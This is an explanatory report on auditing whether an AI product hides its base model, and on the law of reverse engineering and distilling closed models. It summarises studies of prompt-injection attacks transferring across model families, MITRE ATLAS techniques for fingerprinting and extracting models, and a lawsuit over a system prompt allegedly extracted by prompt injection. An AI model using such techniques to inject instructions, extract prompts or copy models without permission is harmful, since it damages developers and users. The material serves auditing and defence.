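Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. In it, developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets and say whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material. They must also say whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it.

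Unlike the EU's rules, the California law has no compute threshold. It covers companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, if the public can use the result. The supplier of the accounting assistant might therefore have to describe its training data in California but not in the EU.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations start in December 2027, will require manufacturers to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in the technical documentation of products with digital components. Manufacturers will not have to publish the SBOM, and the law does not specifically require them to list training data or teacher models.

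### How well developers comply

Outsiders can check compliance only with the public part of these rules. Blankvoort and colleagues accuse large AI developers of skirting the EU's requirement for a training-data summary. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also recorded secrecy about training data, which is consistent with that accusation, although the Index measures openness in general rather than compliance with a law. Both assessments predate the Commission's new powers or only partly overlap with them, so they can't show whether the threat of fines has changed developers' behaviour.

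Model cards are also often incomplete. Adhikesaven and colleagues cite several studies of the problem, one covering 32,111 cards. Their own results show that cards can omit a lot even when the developer is unusually open. ModSleuth's full graph contains 9,112 links, including many from related models outside the four releases. For about 60% of the links, all the evidence came from technical reports, training code or other documents rather than from model or dataset cards on Hugging Face. More than 2,000 links appeared only in code, which few buyers would think to read.

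## How do red teams use these methods?

A buyer who can't get the facts from an inventory or a public summary can ask a red team to look for them. Red teams use many of the same techniques as intruders, but with permission. The *red team* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team as people "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve the organisation's defences.

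Red teams reverse engineer AI products to learn what an attacker could learn, so that the product's owner can limit the leak or prepare for it, and to check whether a supplier's claims are true. An attacker can act on a guess about the base model, because a failed attack usually has few consequences. Accusing a supplier of hiding a base model requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake could harm an innocent company.

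### Model identity in attack frameworks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its *Discover AI Model Family* describes two ways to find out which family of model a target uses. The attacker can read the documentation, or send carefully chosen inputs and classify the answers, as LLMmap does. Knowing the family helps the attacker choose and adapt an attack.

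MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* describes how a product may also reveal details of its underlying model in logs or metadata, much as an identifier in Cursor's traffic revealed that Cursor used Kimi. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers scores that a system returns but its users don't need. A red team would look for such scores in an API's replies, since a full set can reveal the model's hidden dimension.

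Later in an attack, the attacker may try to infer private training data or copy the model through the API. MITRE groups both under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes copying a model by distilling it without the owner's permission.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers both reverse engineering and supply chain checks. It divides the work into four phases, which cover the model, the filters and retrieval around it, the wider system, and live use. In the first phase, teams test whether outsiders can infer the model's architecture, training data or version, or recover its weights or system prompt. OWASP also tells organisations to check a model's provenance and scan it for malware when they acquire it. The guide, which OWASP describes as an introductory primer, gives no error rates for these tests, so teams must measure how often their own methods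 are wrong.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the base model

If a product's base model has public weights, an attacker can download a copy, study it without paying fees or alerting anyone, and look up weaknesses that others have published. An older version of ATLAS, reproduced in CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern*, notes that organisations often train open architectures on their own data, and that knowing the architecture lets an attacker build a more realistic stand-in for the product.

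Attacks developed on the stand-in may then work on the product. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models were usually most vulnerable to attacks built on their own base model, although attacks built on other base models often worked too. Later safety training reduced the attacks' success only moderately.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026) measured how model family affects the transfer of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They developed attacks on one small Qwen model, kept those that worked, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash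 was a partial exception, as one type of attack succeeded 7.7% of the time. The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks and one source model.

The larger Qwen models belong to the same family as the small one but were not derived from it. An attacker may therefore need to know only a target's family, which classifiers such as READER identify more reliably than the exact model.

However, transfer also depends on the individual target, not only on its family. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against such transfers, also found more transfer within families on average, but some targets were weak or strong whatever the source. Attacks from every source succeeded at most 1% of the time on Llama 3 and between 60% and 82% of the time on NeuralChat. Attacks on NeuralChat from Mistral, a model in its own family, succeeded 72% of the time, but attacks from outside the family did about as well,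 so the 72% rate is not strong evidence of a weakness shared within the family.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested 2,679 attacks from a public competition on a range of models and found that attacks that had worked on robust models transferred far better than those that had worked on weak ones. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Anthropic's Opus, where the rate was between 1% and 5%. A red team that can't identify a product's base model can therefore still start with attacks that have worked on robust models.

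An attacker who can query the product may not need a stand-in. On the small Qwen model, Hofer and colleagues had more success with attacks refined using only its answers (45.2%) than with attacks computed from its weights (24.1%). Against GPT-5, attacks refined using its answers succeeded about 5% of the time, and transferred attacks did so less than 1% of the time. Knowing the base model is probably most useful to an attacker when the provider limits or monitors queries.

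### How further training changes the advantage

A supplier's own training can remove much, but not all, of the advantage. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tried five types of text injection on Laya, a model with public weights, and on several fine-tuned copies. The average success rate was 55.8% on the public version and 31.2% on one of the copies. The attacks that worked best on one also tended to work best on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. An attacker who practised on the public version would therefore know which attacks to try first, but would overestimate how often they work.

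Training on examples of attacks reduced the success rate much more, to 2.7%, and to 3.6% on three types of attack that the training had not included. Similarly, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) found that images that successfully attacked a model that processes both images and text often failed after full fine-tuning.

Further training can also create weaknesses that the base model didn't have. According to *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), models became more vulnerable to harmful requests after fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity data, even though their general abilities hardly changed. A red team can use the base model's known faults to decide what to test first, but it still has to test the product itself.

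The team must also make sure that it is testing the right model. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests to official and shadow APIs and scored how harmful each answer was. Under one attack, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90, while the three shadow versions scored about 0.67. A team using one of those shadow versions would have underestimated the risk from Google's model. Under a different attack, one shadow version of GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official version's 0.02.

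### Setting up an audit

Suppose an accounting firm wants to buy an AI assistant from a vendor that says it built the underlying model itself. An employee at the firm thinks the assistant's answers resemble those of Osprey 14B, a public model. The companies, models and results in this example are invented.

The firm hires an outside red team. It can use OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help distinguish teams that use realistic threat models from those that only try jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Before anyone sends a query, the vendor agrees in writing to the tests. The agreement specifies the product version, the test account, the dates, the maximum number of queries and who may see the results. It forbids attempts to copy the model or reach other customers' data.

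Asking permission gives a dishonest vendor time to switch models. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow API providers during their audit. The accounting firm can reduce the risk by agreeing with the vendor on the types of test but keeping the questions secret. The agreement can also let the auditors compare the test account's answers with those from the firm's ordinary trial account.

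The auditors then ask the vendor for a precise declaration, since "our own model" could mean a model trained from scratch or a fine-tuned copy of someone else's. They ask whether training began from random weights, whether any other model's weights went into the product, and whether the vendor trained on another model's answers. They also ask whether a router sends some requests to a different model. The vendor replies that it trained one model from scratch and used no other company's weights or answers.

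Next, the auditors choose three candidate parents: Osprey 14B and two other public models of similar size that came out before the vendor says it began training. They also choose controls, which are models that should resemble the vendor's for reasons other than descent. Cisco has published a list of eight relationships that people mistake for descent, including a shared tokenizer, a similar architecture, and an independent reproduction of another developer's design. The auditors look for controls of these kinds and add two models trained from scratch on financial text.

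### Fixing the threshold

The auditors set the threshold before they see the vendor's score, so that they can't choose one that gives the answer they expect. To set it, they run the test on models whose origins they know, with a system prompt like the one a product would have. They then record the threshold with the date.

The more candidates the auditors test, the stricter their threshold must be. If a test has a 2% chance of wrongly matching an innocent vendor to each candidate, and the errors are independent, then testing five candidates gives about a 10% chance of at least one false match. To keep the total at 2% with three candidates, the auditors need a rate of about 0.67% for each. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.67%, they would need to test about 450 pairs known to be unrelated and find no false matches.

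The rule for combining tests also affects how often honest services are wrongly flagged. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking shadow APIs in four stages, with thresholds fixed in advance, and avoiding any service that fails even one stage. Three of the stages are statistical. If each wrongly flagged 5% of honest services, with independent errors, about 14% would fail at least one. That rate is acceptable for a researcher who can use a different service, but far too high for an accusation.

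### What one flag is worth

The first test in the audit compares the answers of the vendor's model with those of the candidate and control models. The vendor's model agrees with Osprey 14B at a rate above the threshold. The probability that the vendor concealed a base model depends on the test's error rates and on how common concealment is.

As an illustration, suppose that 5 of every 100 vendors conceal a base model. Suppose also that the whole procedure has 85% recall, so it flags 85% of the concealing vendors, and a 2% false-positive rate:

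concealing vendors flagged = 5 × 0.85 = 4.25

innocent vendors flagged = 95 × 0.02 = 1.9

share of flags that are right = 4.25 / (4.25 + 1.9) ≈ 69%

Nearly a third of the flagged vendors would therefore be innocent, even though the test clears 98% of innocent vendors. If the auditors had tested five candidates, each at a 2% false positive rate, without adjusting the threshold, they would have flagged about nine innocent vendors, and only about 32% of the flags would have been correct.

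All these inputs are assumptions, and nobody knows what share of vendors conceal a base model. The accounting firm also didn't pick this vendor at random. If its suspicion came from good evidence, such as a model name in an error message, the starting probability might be 30% instead of 5%. The same test result would then be right about 95% of the time. But the firm can't count the resemblance its employee noticed as separate evidence, because the first test measures much the same thing.

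### Adding a second test

A second test helps most when its errors have different causes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, and the auditors require both to flag the vendor:

| Rule | Concealing vendors flagged | Innocent vendors flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 4.25 | 1.9 | 69% |
| Both tests, with independent errors | 3.61 | 0.04 | 99% |
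| Both tests, when the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 3.61 | 0.95 | 79% |

The price of requiring both is that the auditors now miss 1.39 of the five concealing vendors, up from 0.75.

The last row is closer to what happens when both tests use the same answers. An innocent vendor may have trained on accounting texts that Osprey's developer also used. Its answers would resemble Osprey's, and any test that compares answers could detect the resemblance. Collecting new answers would reduce chance errors but not remove the resemblance. Two such tests can also miss the same vendors, because a close enough imitation could pass both, as Zhang and colleagues note.

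In one of their own results, several flags may have had the same cause. They ran four checks on each shadow endpoint and rated it high-risk if it failed at least three. Service H's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check but failed on the distribution of its answers, its accuracy and the stability of its response times. They suspected shortened reasoning, which could have caused all three failures. The high-risk rating is a good reason to avoid the endpoint, but the failures don't amount to three independent pieces of evidence about which model was running.

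The auditors therefore ask to compare the model's weights with Osprey's. The vendor won't hand over its model, but it lets an independent examiner run the comparison on the vendor's own machines and report only the scores. Shared training data wouldn't make separately trained weights match, so this test's errors should be largely independent of the first test's. The score exceeds the threshold the examiner set beforehand.

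If the vendor had refused, the auditors could have asked to see early saved copies of the model.

### The vendor's reply

The auditors send the vendor their draft report with the dates, methods, thresholds and scores, and allow two weeks for a reply. They have already collected the evidence, so the vendor can't alter the results by changing the service. Under OWASP's guide, teams also discuss and correct a report before anyone acts on it.

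The vendor first replies that some of its training data came from Osprey's answers. This contradicts its declaration and could explain the result of the first test, but not the match in the weights. After an internal check, the vendor reports that it started training from a model supplied by a contractor, who had built it from Osprey 14B. If the auditors had published their draft without waiting, they might have accused the vendor of lying about something it didn't know.

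### Wording the finding

The report should claim no more than the evidence supports:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| No test exceeds its threshold | The tests found no evidence of descent from the three named candidates |
| Only the comparison of answers exceeds its threshold | The answers are consistent with descent from Osprey 14B or a close relative, but shared training data could also explain them |
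| The comparison of weights also exceeds its threshold | The model very probably descends from Osprey 14B |
| The vendor also confirms the origin | The model descends from Osprey 14B, through a model that a contractor supplied |

None of these statements covers the vendor's intent or its rights under Osprey's licence. The report should also include the product version, the dates, the candidates and controls, and both thresholds with their estimated error rates. The auditors should keep the raw answers so others can check the result.

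Cisco sets a stricter standard for declaring that one model descends from another. It accepts official documentation that names the parent, verification of the saved model files, or authoritative analysis by a third party. Similar architectures or names are not enough. In doubtful cases, Cisco labels the models independent. Cisco reasons that a false match can immediately lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while other checks should catch a missed match.

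That default makes sense for a public database of model relationships, but less so for a buyer, who may have no other checks. A missed match could harm a buyer trying to find out whether a known fault in Osprey affects its product. When the evidence is mixed, an auditor should call the result unresolved, because a buyer could mistake "independent" for a clean result.

### Common errors

The most basic error is to leave the true parent model off the list of candidates. The parent might be private or unknown to the auditors, and the controls can't identify it. When auditors report a negative result, they must therefore name the candidates they tested, because the result doesn't rule out any others.

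The vendor may also update the model during the audit. The auditors would then have answers from two models, and a comparison using the combined set might not describe either one. They can detect such a change by repeating some of the first day's questions throughout the test period. The vendor could also show the examiner one model and serve another, so the auditors should confirm that the weights the examiner saw belong to the model that produced the answers, for example by running the same prompts on both.

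Auditors may also mistake a match to a model family for a match to a specific model. Suppose there is also an Osprey 8B, which its developer trained separately. If the answers resemble both models equally, auditors can report only a match to the Osprey family. Cisco treats a model as a descendant of a different-sized model in the same family only if that model's weights were used to make it. Which model the vendor used can affect its obligations, because models in the same family may have different licences. The exact model matters much less to an attacker, since attacks that work on one model often work on others in its family.

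Finally, a test that finds nothing doesn't prove a vendor innocent. With the illustrative figures above, a negative result on the first test lowers the chance of concealment from 5% to about 0.8%, but a starting chance of 30% only falls to about 6%. A vendor that refuses to answer questions may be hiding a base model, or it may have promised a supplier to keep the details confidential. The accounting firm can decline to buy in either case, but it shouldn't report the refusal as evidence of descent.

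## When is reverse engineering a closed model lawful?

The accounting firm's auditors had the vendor's written permission for their tests. Most people who probe a closed model have only an account and the terms they accepted to open it. Whether their probing is lawful depends on what they want to learn, how they got access and what they agreed to. Measuring a model's hidden dimension, for example, could breach a contract without being a crime, though courts have decided few of these questions.

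### Trade secrets in the United States

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Acquiring a trade secret by improper means is unlawful. The Act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage, including by electronic means, but excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means (18 U.S.C. § 1839(6)(A)–(B)).

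Model weights easily qualify as a trade secret, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A structural fact such as the hidden dimension might qualify, but only while it is hard to find. A developer could cite its API's limits on log probabilities and logit bias both as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy and as evidence that outsiders can't readily work out the dimension.

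The outsider's best argument is that querying a publicly sold model is an ordinary way to study a product. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court treated working backwards from a lawfully obtained product as a fair and honest way to learn its secrets. A customer who pays for an API and infers how the model works from its answers seems to be doing the same. One analysis, summarized by the intellectual property association IIPLA, takes this side on distillation. The analysis argues that developers can hardly claim secrecy for outputs that any account holder can see, and that a court is unlikely to find trade secret theft in mass distillation as the developers have described it.

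Developers reply that an API customer never possesses the product, because the developer has chosen to keep the model on its own servers and sell answers under conditions. In Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), Michael Ng, a litigator, says a company can still have a secret after giving many customers access, provided that it discloses information under clear contractual and technical safeguards. His firm represents companies in such disputes, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the law.

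The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court decision. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that collecting so many with a bot could be improper because no human could have done so. It compared using the bot to photographing from the air a secret visible only from above.

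Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article for developers, relies on *Compulife* but also explains its main weakness. The secret in that case was the database that the quotes came from, and the bot was rebuilding it record by record. A distiller infers a model's general behaviour from samples of its answers, which is closer to the usual meaning of reverse engineering. No court has decided whether the reasoning in *Compulife* extends to distillation.

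Using false accounts greatly weakens the outsider's position, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The hardest case is a customer who uses an honest account but breaks a contract term against reverse engineering. Legal Layer argues that knowingly breaking the term should cost the customer the protection of Part B. The objection is that a private contract would then override an exception that Congress wrote into the law. Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court raised a similar objection in his 2003 concurrence in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. He found no authority for using a consumer form contract to change the definition of improper means in California's trade secret law. Beck Reed Riden treats the question as open under the federal Act.

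A company can also be liable for a secret someone else took if it knew, or had reason to know, how that person got it. Suppose a start-up builds on a public model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled a closed model in breach of the closed model's terms. Beck Reed Riden says it isn't obvious how the rule applies, because lawmakers had in mind secrets that pass between identifiable people and companies, not weights that anyone can download.

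Even where the law is clear, proof may be hard to get. A company accused of distillation can say that it collected the other model's answers only to check its own model. In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

The first prominent lawsuit over extracting secrets from a language model concerned a system prompt. On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical question-answering tool, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, analysed the complaint soon afterwards (Hrdy, in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*).

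OpenEvidence let the public ask two questions a week and gave licensed medical professionals unlimited access. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical identification number to get unlimited access, then used prompt injection to make the model reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence, which called the prompt its "crown jewel", sued Pathway for theft of trade secrets, breach of contract, unauthorised access to a computer, and getting around access controls on copyrighted material.

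Hrdy expected the trade secret claim to look strong at first, but she questioned whether the prompt was a secret at all. If a few ordinary questions can reveal a prompt, it may be readily ascertainable. OpenEvidence would also have to show that the prompt was valuable because it was secret, and that its precautions were reasonable for a product open to the public. She doubted that its terms of use created a duty of confidentiality, since users couldn't negotiate them. OpenEvidence would therefore need to show improper means, and the borrowed identification number was useful evidence of that.

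Doximity, a network for medical professionals, became involved in the dispute when it bought Pathway in July 2025. On 15 October 2026, the companies told the judge they had agreed in principle to settle the lawsuit and a counterclaim (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*).

If the settlement becomes final, the court won't decide whether a system prompt can be a trade secret or whether prompt injection is an improper means of acquiring one. Even if OpenEvidence had won, the ruling might have helped other developers only a little, because the judge could have relied on the false credential without addressing a researcher who registers honestly and then asks a model for its instructions.

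### Trade secrets in Europe and China

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects reverse engineering more explicitly. It allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess and that no valid duty bars them from examining.

Legal Layer interprets the directive as allowing a contract to remove this permission, but the text is somewhat ambiguous. The wording about a duty follows the wording about lawful possession, so a researcher could argue that it doesn't apply to publicly available products. But the directive's introduction favours the developer, since it describes reverse engineering as lawful unless a contract provides otherwise. It is also unclear whether a model that stays on its developer's servers counts as a publicly available product.

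The directive also has an exception for people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity in the general public interest. Someone who exposed a supplier's false claim about its model might be able to use this exception. The US Act's immunity for whistleblowers is narrower and mainly covers confidential disclosures to officials or a lawyer.

A 2025 Chinese case concerned copying the model itself. ByteDance's video app Douyin had an effect that turned a user's picture into a comic-style drawing, and a rival camera app offered a similar one. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the rival had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model without permission. It held that China's unfair competition law protected the structure and parameters as a competitive interest, so Douyin did not have to prove they were a trade secret.

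The ruling helps a developer who can show that two models' weights match, as in the tests on Huawei's Pangu. It offers less support for a complaint about distillation, because a student model has its own weights. It also does not find that an outsider breaks the law by estimating a model's size or comparing its answers with another model's.

### Terms of service

Most investigators face the clearest restrictions in contracts. Under OpenEvidence's terms, as Hrdy quotes them, no part of its content "may be reverse engineered or included in other software". OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", according to Beck Reed Riden. Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms banned reverse engineering its services and, without its approval, using them to train competing models. Google's terms for its Gemini API have specifically banned attempts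 to extract parameter weights.

These clauses affect different methods. A researcher who trains a small classifier to recognise models by their answers is not making an imitation frontier model, but might still break a general ban on reverse engineering, which could cover almost any attempt to infer how a model is built. Hrdy quotes another OpenEvidence clause that bans access by scripts or other automated tools. That would rule out most of the statistical tests, which need hundreds or thousands of queries.

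US courts often enforce such terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) an appeals court upheld a licence inside a software box that restricted the use of a telephone database, even though copyright did not protect the listings. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) another appeals court upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering. But a developer has to show that the customer accepted its terms, and federal copyright law can sometimes override them. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public posts, partly because X was using its terms to create a private version of copyright that conflicted with federal copyright law. A company accused of collecting a model's answers could make a similar argument, although no court has settled whether it would work.

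The EU's Software Directive lets someone with a right to use a copy of a program observe and test how it works, and a contract can't remove that right. An API customer has no copy, so the rule is more likely to help someone who runs the software on their own machine.

A contract generally binds only those who accept it. A company that trains on a model's answers it found on the public web may never have agreed to the developer's terms. Legal Layer describes such training as the hardest kind of distillation for a developer to challenge. If a researcher commits a small breach, the developer may struggle to show financial loss, but it can close the researcher's account without going to court.

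Buyers can use contracts to protect themselves. Legal Layer suggests a clause in which the supplier guarantees that it did not build its model from anyone else's outputs or data in breach of their terms, and promises to cover the buyer's losses if it did. A small supplier may be unable to pay, and one that doesn't know its base model's history can't truthfully give the guarantee. If the supplier refuses to sign, the buyer learns of the problem before paying.

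### Computer misuse

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a database he was allowed to use, but for a forbidden purpose. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the law applies only to areas of a computer that are off limits to the user.

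By this reasoning, a customer who sends forbidden questions through a valid account probably commits no crime under the Act. However, the court did not decide whether contracts and policies can make part of a system off limits, or whether only technical barriers can. According to IIPLA's summary, using false identities, misrepresenting credentials or getting around access controls can lead to civil or criminal liability, but ordinary breaches of terms usually don't.

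A researcher is in a weaker legal position after a provider closes their account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The company had also switched IP addresses to get past a block. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban could face a similar claim.

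Since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. It leaves out a good deal of AI research. Someone looking for a backdoor has a good claim to be studying a security flaw, but someone checking whether a supplier concealed its base model may not. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing.

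### Anti-circumvention law

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. In the 2024 round, supporters requested an exemption that would let researchers bypass these measures to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour.

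The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office thought the research was important, but found that the obstacles the exemption's supporters described came mostly from companies' terms and account bans rather than from the law against circumvention. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The refusal therefore doesn't make such research illegal. An earlier exemption for good-faith security research remains in force, but it doesn't clearly cover studies of bias or provenance.

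It is also unsettled whether a jailbreak circumvents an access control. A developer could argue that the model's instructions guard its contents as a password would. A researcher could reply that the model is only producing text in response to a question the service accepted. OpenEvidence's claim under this law might have given a judge reason to decide the question.

### Copyright and extracted text

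Copyright gives a model's developer little protection against people who collect the model's answers. US copyright protects works by human authors, so a developer may own no rights in text its model generated. Legal Layer notes that OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the user, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to sue that user for copying it.

People whose works were used as training data have a stronger claim, and text extracted from the model is part of their evidence. The music publishing arms of Sony and Warner sued Anthropic in August 2026, alleging that it illegally downloaded lyrics and that Claude can reproduce them word for word (Reuters' *Sony, Warner Music sue Anthropic over songs used in AI training* (2026)). Reproduced lyrics could help show that Claude was trained on them, but not that Anthropic downloaded them illegally.

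Such evidence can also affect whether training counts as fair use, the US copyright exception for certain unlicensed uses. In 2025, two judges in California held that training on books was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Beck Reed Riden points out that the *Bartz* judge noted that the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and the *Kadrey* judge found that Meta's Llama could not produce enough of the authors' text to matter.

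Researchers have since recovered almost all of a few famous books from another version of Llama. This doesn't show the judge was wrong about the books in *Kadrey*, because models memorise some books far more fully than others. A lawyer relying on extraction needs results for the client's own work. General claims can also be challenged. For example, Cooper disputes the figure of 85% to 90% that Beck Reed Riden cites.

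Developers have also attacked how opponents obtained such text. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached many examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The newspaper said it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

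OpenAI's objection is relevant to how often an ordinary reader would see such text, and therefore to how much the outputs harm the newspaper's business. It is much less relevant to whether the model memorised the articles, unless the prompts contained part of the text. Investigators should therefore keep a record of everything they send to the model.

GEMA, a German music rights society, obtained song lyrics from ChatGPT by asking for them in simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were themselves copies, and that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible for the lyrics in the answers.

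### US policy on distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, sent government agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration committed to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum doesn't ban anything, and according to IIPLA's summary, Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of fostering open models.

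The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 April as H.R. 8283. It would require the government to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" and foreign networks that sell them false accounts. Just Security says the attackers' names would go on a public list. Officials would have to consider restricting exports to them, and the president could freeze their assets.

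As introduced, the bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid using outputs in this way. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

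An outsider who only measures a model's hidden dimension or compares its answers falls outside this definition, because they don't train or improve a second model. But some investigators do. Li and colleagues trained imitations of models they couldn't see inside, and fingerprint classifiers are also models trained on other models' outputs. If the developer's terms forbid such training, the investigator could meet the definition's wording.

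The penalties apply only to foreign persons, but they aren't limited to those in China or Russia. The bill defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack on a closed American model, so a European university could in principle qualify. Congress plainly has larger targets in mind, and officials would have discretion, but the bill as introduced has no exemption for research. It exempts only model training allowed by the owner's terms or permission.

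In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado objects to this reliance on private terms because they vary between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. She wants the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and proposes explicit safe harbours for academic research, open-source development and security testing. She also asks for a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, which would otherwise depend heavily on accusations by AI companies.

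A House committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. Congress had still not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. She was also still calling for export sanctions on the Chinese companies accused of distillation.

| Measure | Status | Effect on distillation | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|
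| White House memorandum | Issued 23 April 2026 | Directs agencies but bans nothing | Recognises legitimate distillation |
| H.R. 8283 | Approved by committee; not law by mid-November 2026 | Public list, possible export limits and frozen assets | No research exemption as introduced |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sponsors announced it in October 2026 | Voluntary standards for preventing attacks | NIST would have to define an attack |

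The third measure, a bipartisan bill, would ask NIST to write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to separate attacks from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. A careful definition of an attack could help researchers even though the standards would not be binding.

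A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes the rule as a separate pressure on the same companies. It applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anyone's model, so it isn't a sanction for distillation.

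Sanctions could also affect American companies that have done no distillation. Just Security warns that blocking a Chinese developer's assets would raise difficult questions for US firms with products built on that developer's public models. Cursor would face these questions if the government sanctioned Moonshot, because it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi.

### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. They also asked companies to promise not to close these researchers' accounts for such testing, with an independent body such as a university helping to decide who qualifies. The second promise matters because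 closing an account can end a study even if the researcher has broken no law.

HackerOne, a company that runs security testing programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and to waive conflicting terms. It binds only those companies, and only for systems they control. If a company's product runs on another developer's model, the company's promise doesn't stop that developer from closing the researcher's account.

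OpenAI and Anthropic also protect researchers who report security flaws under their disclosure policies, and both have offered some researchers free or subsidised access. These programmes suit people looking for flaws better than people checking a company's claims, because an undeclared base model or a wrong parameter count may not qualify as a flaw. A company can also write its rules to exclude such questions and choose which researchers to admit.

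A company can allow more for a single project. OpenAI's approval let Carlini and colleagues confirm their results, though they withheld some at the company's request. An investigator who suspects a company of deception can't count on such permission, because it depends on the company's goodwill.

A researcher who lacks permission but uses an honest account, sends a moderate number of queries and trains no competing model has a reasonable case under US trade secret and computer misuse law. The most likely penalty is a closed account, but a lawsuit remains possible if the terms forbid reverse engineering, and defending one can be expensive even if the researcher wins. Using false credentials, opening a new account after a ban, or continuing to test after a written demand to stop would make that case much harder to defend.
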